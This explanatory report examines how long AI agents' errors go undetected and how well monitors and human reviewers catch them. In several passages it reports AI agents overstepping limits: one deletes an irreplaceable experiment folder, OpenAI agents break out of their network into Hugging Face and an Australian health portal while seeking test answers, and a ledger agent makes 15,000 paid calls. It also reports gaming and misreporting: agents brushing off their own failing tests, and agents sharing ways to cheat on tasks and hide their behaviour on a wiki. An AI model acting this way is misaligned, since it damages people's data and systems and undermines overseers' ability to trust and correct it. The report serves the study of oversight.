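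Training models on annotated runs may help. Rahman and colleagues trained a much smaller model this way and used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. This raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of software repairs. Choosing among finished runs differs from stopping a bad one early, but a workflow could use such a model before it passes a result to the next step.

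### What agents notice on their own

The same study covers 2,518 runs in software repair, command-line work and biological data analysis. In 38.5% of runs, the agents never noticed their first mistake, and in 69.5% they never solved the task after making it. Agents that noticed had usually received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, an agent caught its mistake in only about one run in seven.

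In about 84% of the failed software and command-line runs, annotators labeled the last step correct. A reviewer who checked only that step would have found no error. However, some of these agents may have ended by reporting that they could not finish the task, which can be a correct last step.

In about 43% of the failed runs, the annotators found that several weak decisions had added up to the failure, with no single decisive mistake. Such a failure has no clear starting point, although Zhao and colleagues assigned a decisive error to every failed run. The two studies took many of their runs from the same public collection, so where they agree, one does not independently confirm the other.

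Rahman and colleagues found that in software repair, agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. In command-line work, agents usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. The researchers suggest that the difference arises because software comes with tests, which expose mistakes the agent has missed and confirm when a correction works. They consider the contrast preliminary because the samples were smaller, and the command-line tasks may also have been harder. But it fits the finding that agents rarely catch an error without outside feedback.

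Mistakes also clustered. The next step was wrong 3% to 5% of the time after a correct step, and 40% to 58% of the time after a wrong one. Difficult tasks may explain part of this difference, because every step in them is more likely to be wrong.

Some damage does not affect the result that the final test checks. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project, deleted the largest folder it could find, and completed the task. The folder held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Between 3 and 14 of the successful runs included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged the logs. All of them would pass a final test of the requested result, so the damage would go unnoticed until someone looked for the missing files.

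### Defects that later stages inherit

Most of the agents in these studies ran on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer ones have since replaced. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents on recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent built a software feature and then extended its own code in one or more further stages. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agent never saw the results. This resembles the invoice workflow, where step 2 isn't told whether step 1 was right.

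The agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of cases, but the whole feature worked at the end in only 28.5%. For the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, the rates were 83.6% and 49.3%. A stage's new functions worked 70.2% of the time if the previous stage had passed and 22.6% if it had failed. Hard tasks alone could produce such a gap, so the team also compared different agents at the same stage of the same task, and found a gap nearly as large (72.6% against 29.0%). Defects from earlier stages at least partly caused 72.9% of the failures in later stages.

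In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Claude Opus 5.5 missed it in about 95% of these stages and GPT-6 Astra in 96%, so the problem persists in newer models. The overall rate is much higher than the 38.5% that Rahman and colleagues found, probably in part because many of the agents in that study got error messages from the environment. Three language models labeled the stages, including one that Tencent, the company behind the study, was developing and testing. A team member checked 60 of these stages without seeing the labels and agreed with them on 56.

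When agents identified an earlier error, they fixed it in 34 of 50 stages. In the multi-agent runs, where agents had often noticed only that they were repeating themselves, no response fully removed the error. An alert that identifies the wrong value is therefore likely to be more useful than one that reports unusual behavior.

Testing only the newest part also missed errors. Of the 273 runs that passed the last stage's test, 69 failed the test of the whole feature.

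The agents also wrote and ran their own tests, but the results were almost useless for telling whether the code worked. The new functions worked in 52.7% of stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, compared with 45.2% when those tests failed. One reason is that an agent that misreads a requirement can build the same misreading into its test. After a failed stage, a pass on the agent's own test was correct only 24.5% of the time.

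In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with an agent's own tests failing, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its work or older than the current stage. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code from before the stage, but *FEATUREARC* records only 23 cases in which an agent did so.

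## Records of agents in everyday use

None of these studies tracks an error past the end of a run. Tracking errors for longer requires records of an agent that works every day and delivers results to people who use them. The most complete public record covers one person's AI assistant. At least some dates are also known for incidents at a few companies.

### One assistant and 22 silent failures

The assistant that Wu studied has run on a single Mac since early March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs collect articles, write summaries and maintain a store of notes, and the system sends the results to its user over WhatsApp and Discord. Wu built the system and maintains it with Claude as a programming partner, but the assistant itself runs on other models, mainly from the Qwen3 family. By June, the system had 4,286 automatic tests and 827 further checks.

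Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu wrote full accounts of 22 silent failures, which lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The table groups them by how each error escaped notice.

| How the error escaped notice | Failures | Example | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Mac behaved differently from the development machine | 1 | An unusual character crashed a monitoring script | 7 days |
| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and carried on without it | 5 days |
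| An error message disappeared or lost its details | 5 | An alert read only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" | 2 days |
| The system turned faulty input into plausible text | 4 | A weekly review consisted of leftover headings | Weeks |
| Someone forgot a step, or a diagnostic tool did not work | 8 | Backups to an external drive failed | 60 days |

Wu and Claude chose the categories and sorted the failures into them, and nobody repeated the classification independently. Claude also helped write the accounts and drafted the paper. Wu has published all 22 accounts, so another researcher could redo the classification.

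In most of these failures, some evidence existed early. Wu counted at least 28 occasions when an error signal was present somewhere in the system but did not reach a person in a usable form. The "Bad Gateway" alert is typical. A backup provider refused a request because the day's free quota was used up, and gave this reason in its reply. Three programs then passed the error along, each shortening it, so the alert that arrived contained no hint of what to fix.

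The 13-hour failure began when the agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" in a file named HEARTBEAT.md, which it treated as a notepad. The surrounding software treated any text in that file as an instruction for the model to answer with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention. Another program deleted the code word from outgoing messages, so the user's messages got no reply, although every component worked as designed. Wu has since blocked the agent from writing to such files.

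### An error message that became an industry analysis

The failures that produced plausible text are the ones with no close parallel in older systems. Wu traces one of them from a single bad character to a false news analysis:

1. Every night, a job has a language model extract interesting points from about 290 notes and then combine them into an analysis. One night, the material included a malformed character copied from a website.
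2. The character crashed the program that was writing the request to the model. An incomplete request went out, and an error message came back: "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The job printed error messages to the same channel as its results, so the next program stored the messages as if they were points from the notes.
4. The model received these messages with an instruction to look for common themes. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data, and the crisis was invented.
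5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

Hugging Face did suffer a real break-in that summer, described below, but it had no connection with this digest.

Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible". The reader gets a false sign that all is well, whereas in a gray failure the monitor gets no sign of the problem. In Singh and Pawar's Boeing example, anyone with the company's filing could correct the false cost figure, but a reader of this digest had no figure to look up and could discover the mistake only by searching for other news of the crisis.

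The most important repair was a one-line change that sent error messages to a separate channel. Wu also changed the prompts of all nine jobs that call a language model, adding instructions not to invent information. In one job, the kinds of statement these instructions targeted, such as long chains of cause and effect, became 53% to 92% less common. These figures measure a change in how the model writes, so the number of false statements may have fallen by less.

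Accurate input can also lead to a false report. A model writing an evening digest received a list of research papers relevant to the user's project, with no label explaining why the list was there. The model concluded that the project had released a new version, so it announced the release and made up a source for it. For the weekly review in the table, the call to the model failed, and a simple fallback program filled the page with leftover headings and recorded that the model had done the work.

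The invoice company could prevent the first kind of failure by having step 4 accept only ledger entries. If an error message arrived instead, the step would stop, and management would get no report that day, which is much easier to notice than a false one.

### A backup fault and its blocked diagnostic tools

In the longest failure, backups to an external drive stopped with a message that the operation was not permitted. Over several weeks Wu tested six explanations, including the drive's format, file ownership and a loose connection, and the data ruled out all six.

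The actual cause was a macOS privacy rule. Programs that the scheduler starts cannot read certain locations unless the user has granted them "Full Disk Access". The diagnostic tools ran under the same restriction. When one tried to list the programs using the drive, macOS blocked the request and the tool returned nothing. The diagnosis script recorded this empty result as normal. Wu found the cause only in the macOS log, which listed the blocked requests.

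Wu's tools now record a refusal separately from an empty result, a distinction that agents also need. The coding agent in Zhao and colleagues' study treated a command that printed nothing as successful. Similarly, an agent looking for earlier bills from the repair firm might take "access denied" to mean that there are none.

Weeks before Wu solved the backup fault, an old alert was still in the chat history. When the user asked about something else, the model replied with instructions to grant the scheduler Full Disk Access. Wu classifies this as a fabrication because nothing in the conversation supported it, though it happened to point toward the cause of the fault.

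This error went unnoticed for less than the full 60 days. Wu spent several weeks of that time investigating, and in one passage calls the whole period an investigation. Wu's lower limit is approximate too, since the study also describes a nine-hour outage.

### The reader who noticed

A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures, or roughly 15 of the 22. Typical clues were a shallow-looking digest, a message that arrived in two parts, or a missing analysis from the day before. The tests found almost none, as expected in a study that excludes the failures they caught. The 70% is more informative because it shows how often a reader, rather than some other means, found what the tests had missed.

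The share is still rough and comes from one unusual reader, Wu, who built the assistant, knew what each digest should look like and had a personal interest in it. A manager who receives 40 routine reports a week would probably notice less.

Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the output as an ordinary user would, without writing any code, and reports that this still finds more than the automatic checks do. A language model also reviews the previous day's output. It has found real problems, including a fabrication and two bugs in its own code. But its findings also need checking, because it once flagged a text as cut short when it had only been given a sample.

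### Distance from the nearest observer

Wu argues that how long an error goes unnoticed depends on how far it is from the nearest observer rather than on how complex the code is. A bug inside a program usually shows up in a test or on the next run. The errors that went unnoticed for a long time arose between parts that were each simple and correct, such as the list of jobs and the schedule that starts them.

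Wu wrote and tested a new job and entered it in the list of jobs, but nobody added it to the schedule, so it never ran. A job that never runs writes no log, so a monitor that searches the logs for errors finds nothing. Wu's solution was a reconciliation program, which regularly compares the jobs that should exist with those the computer has scheduled and finds any that are missing.

The argument is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. Wu judged distance and complexity, rather than measuring them, and did so after learning how long each failure had lasted. Someone who already knows that a failure lasted a long time can take that as proof that no observer was near. A fairer test would be to rate every component's distance and complexity in advance and then see which failures last longest.

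An observer's distance also can't fully explain how long errors go unnoticed. The weekly review went straight to the user, yet it passed casual inspection for weeks because it looked normal. A nearby observer may see signs of an error sooner but still take just as long to recognize them.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, reached a similar conclusion from 150 incidents in open-source projects and companies. They found that the largest share of silent problems came from failures in what one component passes to another. In their main example, a language model answered questions using documents selected by a search program. Rebuilding the search index changed the scale of its similarity scores, so the program began to pass on irrelevant documents and the model gave confident wrong answers. The system's F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.59, but nobody noticed for 11 days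 because each component passed its own health checks. A drop that large would probably have shown up on the first day if the system had been tested daily on questions with known answers.

Paul and Nandy also estimate that checking the meaning of the data that components exchange reduced silent problems between them by 81%, and that strict data formats reduced failures at the boundaries between components by 92%. These figures come partly from faults planted in a test system and partly from comparisons between similar incidents with and without the safeguard. Teams that install safeguards may be more careful in other ways, which would exaggerate the benefit. The percentages measure how many failures occurred or spread, not how long they lasted.

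### Breaking the system to test its alarms

Several of Wu's failures lasted because an alarm did not work. During the nine-hour outage, a filter for quiet hours suppressed the alerts, even on the emergency channel. A second safeguard wrote a warning to a log without alerting anyone, and a third restarted the program and reported success without checking that it was running. The monitoring script in the table was down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it.

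Partway through the study, Wu examined whether the automatic checks could have prevented the first 15 failures. They could not have fully prevented any, but could have given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Wu added new checks after each failure, and judged that these would block 13 of the 15 kinds if they happened again.

Both results need caution. The sample could not include failures that the checks had prevented, so we should expect a score near zero. The 13 kinds include some that the new checks would only partly block, and the number is based on the judgment of the people who wrote the checks, not on a count of repeated failures. Still, it is reasonable to expect a check to work better against a known problem than against one that nobody has imagined.

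Fixing one instance of an error did not prevent it from recurring. Two days after Wu corrected a missing line in one script, an automatic editing tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. No problem recurred after Wu wrote a program to search all the code for it, but these programs were at most a few weeks old when the study ended.

Wu tests an alarm by deliberately causing the problem it is meant to detect, waiting for the alarm and then undoing the damage. In one test the alarm did not go off. The investigation showed that 67 of the system's checks had run no code for months, because the program that ran them looked for their instructions in the wrong field. All 67 had been reporting success, so without a deliberate test they were hard to tell apart from working checks that had found no problems.

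In a larger exercise, Wu staged 16 destructive scenarios, ten based on past failures and six on suspected gaps. The defenses missed some at first and caught all 16 only after Wu added checks for the ones they had missed.

The invoice company could test its own alarms in the same way. Once a month, someone could raise one amount by $6,000 in a copy of the ledger and record how long a clerk takes to report the error. Besides checking whether the agent reads correctly, as test invoices do, this exercise would show whether the alert reaches the clerk and whether she mistakes the error for a price change. The copy must not be connected to the payment system, or the company might pay the false amount.

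### Old incidents in OpenAI's logs

Companies rarely publish accounts as detailed as Wu's, but a series of incidents at OpenAI in 2026 shows how long agent activity can go unnoticed even at a leading AI company. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped their network and broken into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agent had been free for a week before the company noticed.

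According to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*, teams at OpenAI observed misaligned agent activity in late May but did not raise the alarm. Some staff therefore had relevant evidence almost two months before the announcement.

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The first diagnosis suggests closing a gap in the network, while the second also gives a reason to search for other cases, because a model that behaves this way on one hard task may do so on others.

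By mid-September, OpenAI's staff had searched their logs and found roughly two dozen incidents involving AI agents, according to one insider's estimate in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026), and the number was still rising. In several of these incidents, the company had not noticed the agents' actions for months. OpenAI expected the review to take months more. By early October, it had alerted more than 100 organizations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

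The logs already contained the evidence, so most of the delay occurred because nobody had searched them. Anthropic, Google and Meta also found similar behavior by their own agents after the Hugging Face incident prompted them to look. The number of incidents a company finds also depends on how widely it searches. Seetharaman and colleagues write that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged investigators from extending the Hugging Face inquiry to other incidents, which OpenAI denies.

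People outside OpenAI discovered many of the cases. In September, a small group of investigators found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a nearly abandoned German wiki and used it to exchange ways to cheat on tasks and hide their behavior. Other activity included messages left on websites, which OpenAI calls "agent spam". A website's owner may notice such a message more easily than the company whose agent wrote it.

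One case has enough dates to separate the developer's delay in learning of an error from that of the government it affected. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI's agents broke into a government health data portal in June, that OpenAI discovered this in August, and that it told the government on 10 September in an e-mail to a general inbox. By this account, OpenAI took one to three months to notice the break-in, and the government took 10 to 14 weeks plus however long the e-mail went unread. As in the Equifax case, the organization that caused the error and the people it affected learned of it at different times.

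Unlike a misread invoice, these incidents happened largely while OpenAI was training and testing its models, and some of the agents tried to hide what they were doing. Most have no published start date, so they can't give an average time to detection. They still show that keeping complete logs does little to speed up detection if nobody searches them.

### Fifteen thousand calls in an hour

A much more conspicuous failure came to light faster. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security company. A global financial services provider had assigned an agent to resolve discrepancies in its ledger, with permission to read and change the billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and its tool for formatting the record failed, but it kept trying to correct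 the record. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

The agent had evidence of the problem from the start because the tool had failed. But it responded by trying again, and nothing in the system forced it to stop or ask for help. People noticed within the hour, presumably because the cost or the disrupted transactions were hard to miss.

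Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, recommends a fixed limit that the software checks before every paid call. The agent averaged more than four calls a second, so a limit of 200 would have stopped it in less than 50 seconds, at a cost of about $670. An alert about spending might have arrived too late, and someone would still have had to read it. With the limit, the same program detects the problem and responds to it, as with the pipeline that held back the contact records without e-mail addresses.

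Such a limit detects only unusual activity, so it would not catch the misread repair bill. It would also have to allow for busy days, or it would stop correct runs at the end of each month, when there is the most to reconcile.

The damage was worse because the agent had permission to change the billing databases directly. If it could only have proposed changes, its repeated attempts would still have wasted money on calls, but they could not have altered live data.

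### Matching checks to stakes and reversibility

Monitoring an AI agent in real time can cost about as much as running it, according to *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a paper from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. A badly adjusted monitor may also send people more alerts than they can handle or miss serious failures. The paper therefore proposes reserving the strongest real-time checks, which can stop an agent or call in a person, for agents whose errors would do the most harm, judged by three factors.

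The first factor is the stakes, which are high when an agent can access sensitive financial data or change critical code, and low when it schedules a meeting or summarizes a text. The second is reversibility. Payments, deletions and sent messages are hard to undo, unlike actions in a test environment. The third is what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in more complicated ways than one that follows a fixed procedure.

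The ledger agent would have stood out on all three factors, because it worked with financial data, its changes affected live transactions, and nothing limited its attempts. In the invoice workflow, a check matters most just before the payment, because step 3 can reverse a ledger entry, but the company may have trouble getting $6,000 back from the repair firm. The program could hold every payment until the amount matched the scan or the purchase order. An overnight check would be enough for how invoices are assigned to accounts.

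The low rating for summaries is harder to apply in a workflow. Step 4 only summarizes the ledger, but management may use its report to cut next year's repair budget. The stakes of a step depend on how people and later steps use its output, which the step's designer may not know. Reversibility also changes over time. The repair bill, for example, is harder to correct once the report has gone out.

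## Experiments on people who check automated work

Many of the checks described so far end with a person who reads something and decides whether it is right. People can be good at this. A reader noticed about 70% of the silent failures that Wu studied. In the invoice workflow, the reader might be a clerk who approves each payment. If the scan is next to the ledger entry and she looks at both numbers, she could spot the wrong $7,300 in seconds. Psychologists have studied for decades when people in her position stop checking.

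### A system that is usually right

People tend to check a machine less once it has proved reliable, which researchers call automation complacency. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard contradictory information. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on both. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed with the automated one for a person's attention, so a clerk who approves payments between phone calls is at particular risk. According to the review, both problems affect experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate either.

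The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large automation bias can be. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

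Wrong suggestions may explain only part of this gap, since correct ones may have helped the radiologists. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much starting with them contributed.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) isolated the effect of expected reliability on checking, though with an AI model as the reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts written by another model and could look up companies' financial statements one line at a time. When the researchers told it that the error rate was 3%, although it was really 30%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average. All 20 times it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. The result is not direct evidence about people, but a company that replaces its clerk with a second model may face the same problem.

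### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment, published by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, in which participants searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarizes the usual explanation, which is that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target.

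One objection to such experiments is that participants respond too fast. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses of rare targets were hasty responses that people could correct if given the chance. A clerk should therefore be able to reopen a payment she has just approved.

Haste of this kind is a less likely explanation for the cancers that radiologists missed at a Boston hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Including the added cases, about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the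 15 cancers that had been missed during normal work.

The radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study, so the number of cancers was not the only difference between the two settings. But that difference in knowledge should have made them more careful in the hospital, where they believed a patient's health depended on their answer. The study is therefore good evidence that the effect also occurs in professionals who are responsible for the result.

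In a game that simulates baggage screening, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Each frequency is for a single type of item, such as one type of weapon, so even if 1% of an agent's outputs are wrong, a particular kind of error, such as a misread first digit, may be rare enough to be overlooked.

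How precisely reviewers know what to look for also matters. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, participants searched for specific objects and for anything that belonged to a broad category. When the category targets were rarer than the specific ones, participants missed 37.5% of the category targets and 5% of the specific ones. A clerk will probably do better when told to "compare this amount with the scan", which is specific, than when told to "check this invoice for errors", which covers a broad category.

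### Attention over a long watch

In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of these the longer they watched. Later research has confirmed that detection declines as people watch for longer and as signals get rarer, according to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026).

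This effect is harder to apply to a clerk than the other two are. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in such experiments are brief, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss one. A mammogram or an invoice stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A tired clerk can still approve an invoice too quickly, but she has more than one chance to see the error.

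Two studies of people who review AI output found changes that resemble a decline in attention. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found behavioral signs of habituation in people who reviewed AI code, whose approval rate changed gradually. The researchers had expected the language of the reviewers' comments to deteriorate, but it did not. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators who assessed several language models over three rounds grew more willing to accept speculative statements as "good enough". Neither study shows that fatigue was the cause, since reviewers who come to trust a system would behave similarly.

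### Two hundred approvals a day

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 agent outputs a day, 1 in 500 is wrong, and she catches half of the errors. On average, she receives an error every 2.5 days and catches one every five days. The other half go unnoticed unless something later reveals them, such as a supplier's complaint.

In a year of 250 working days, she reviews 50,000 outputs containing 100 errors and misses 50 of them. The company logs only the 50 she catches, all within a day, so its recorded detection latency looks excellent. The agent also appears to make one error per 1,000 outputs, half its true rate. If the reviewer believes this figure and checks less, she will catch fewer errors and the agent will look even more reliable. At the 27% catch rate for the rarest items in the baggage game, she would miss 73 errors a year.

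She will also question some correct outputs. If she questions only 1% of them, she will raise two false alarms a day, or ten for every real error she catches. Her colleagues may then start to dismiss her doubts, as people do with automated alerts.

A reviewer who checks 200 outputs in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. She would have more time if the agent flagged doubtful outputs. Wang and colleagues cite a test called READY, in which two systems' accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An agent's accuracy alone therefore does not show how much of its work people will need to review. Smaller batches would also give the reviewer more time per output and more rest, but errors would be just as rare in a batch of 50 as in one of 200.

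### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check an agent's work when nothing seems wrong. Thirty-six people who knew some Python had an agent write six short functions. In two of the tasks, the code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. In another two, the tests failed and a comment explained the problem. The researchers had told everyone that code could pass the tests and still be wrong.

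Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have identified most of the bad approvals.

Most of the failures happened despite some checking. In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but testing one charge with an equal refund did, because the total should have been zero.

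| What happened to the silent defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| Participant relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Participant made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Participant tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Participant recognized the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
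| Participant fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence of the defect, and more time on the same general checks would not have helped. Participants spent 10.8 minutes per task when they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not, but some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. At 10.8 minutes each, 200 outputs would take 36 hours.

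After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made additional checks about as often (in 91% of cases, compared with 92% before), but chose and interpreted them better. The experiment had no control group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

It is less clear whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects when they had not yet seen a visible failure in that round. They fixed 50% (12 of 24) when the defect came right after a visible failure, but only 9% (1 of 11) when a correct task came between the two. Dissanayake and colleagues cautiously suggest that the extra care wears off quickly, but then the rate should have returned to about 39% instead of falling to 9%. The 11 cases came from only six people, so chance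 may have played a large part.

The results are also specific to these defects, since participants fixed between 8% and 75% of them depending on the task. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners fixed 17%, but using AI agents frequently did not help participants fix more.

### What reviewers see beside the answer

Two other experiments varied what people saw when they judged an AI system's answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

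In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers that an agent had found by browsing the web. The employees saw the agent's work as a flowchart of its steps, as text with links to screenshots, or as a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Task | Shown with the answer | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when it was right |
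|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Nothing | 21.8% | 67.2% |
| | Explanation | 17.2% | 78.2% |
| | Sources | 31.8% | 73.4% |
| | Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 79.9% |
| Web research | Flowchart of steps | 39.1% | 91.7% |
| | Text with linked screenshots | 52.2% | 83.3% |
| | Requirements and assumptions | 65.2% | 100% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. Sources helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but adding an explanation removed most of the improvement in rejecting wrong answers. Catch rates for wrong answers were low partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot.

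Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. The low click rate is hard to reconcile with *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,503 US adults in which many reported checking AI output, for instance against other online sources. The invoice company could avoid the problem by showing the relevant part of the scan beside the amount, so that the clerk doesn't have to open anything.

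The web research figures are less reliable, because each display came with different tasks and only two wrong answers. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's steps looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little besides those steps.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

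A company could also make reviewers write down their own answer before they see the agent's. This is a cognitive forcing function, psychologists' term for a step that makes people think before they accept advice. None of these three experiments tested one. The clerk would have to type the amount from the scan herself, which would give an independent reading but repeat the work the agent was meant to save.

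### Reviewers with something at stake

One participant in the coding study said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and not worth much effort. People who answer for the result may try harder, and in some jobs their reviews clearly work. *For the record*, a review of speech recognition in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers expect to find errors when they are that common, so the result may not apply to an agent that is wrong once in 500 times. Omissions were harder to catch than wrong words, because a reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

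*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that looked for signs that doctors copied a language model's assessments. Notes by doctors who received the assessments were practically indistinguishable from notes by doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors did not copy them, but it does not show whether they would have caught a wrong assessment.

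People responsible for checking an agent's work do not always have time to do it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing the information that agents showed them because they were short of time, tired or shown too much. Experienced users may choose more deliberately when to pay attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code let it act without approval more often, but also interrupted it more often.

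### Planting errors to test the reviewer

In the example of the 200 approvals, the company can't calculate the 50% catch rate from its log, but it can estimate the rate by planting errors. Evans and colleagues propose using their method of planting cases among mammograms as a routine audit. The planted cases had invented names and histories, and no radiologist reported recognizing one. The system told radiologists that a case was planted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report. As in the alarm tests, the invoice company must ensure that none of its planted payments go out.

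A few planted errors give only a rough estimate. If the reviewer catches 10 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. If she catches 50 out of 100, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%, but at two planted errors a week, the company would need almost a year to plant 100. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

Planted errors might also make reviewers more alert, but a few of them probably won't. Planting two a week among 1,000 outputs would raise the error rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, which is still very low. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and participants were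 told whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

The clerk could start each morning with 20 practice invoices, half of them wrong, and see her results at once. This feedback may also teach her what to look for. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of 73 people who use agents, those who had already experienced a type of failure rated it as easier to notice. The practice would take her perhaps half an hour a day, and she would probably question more correct invoices afterwards. It may be worth the time for payments that the company can't get back.
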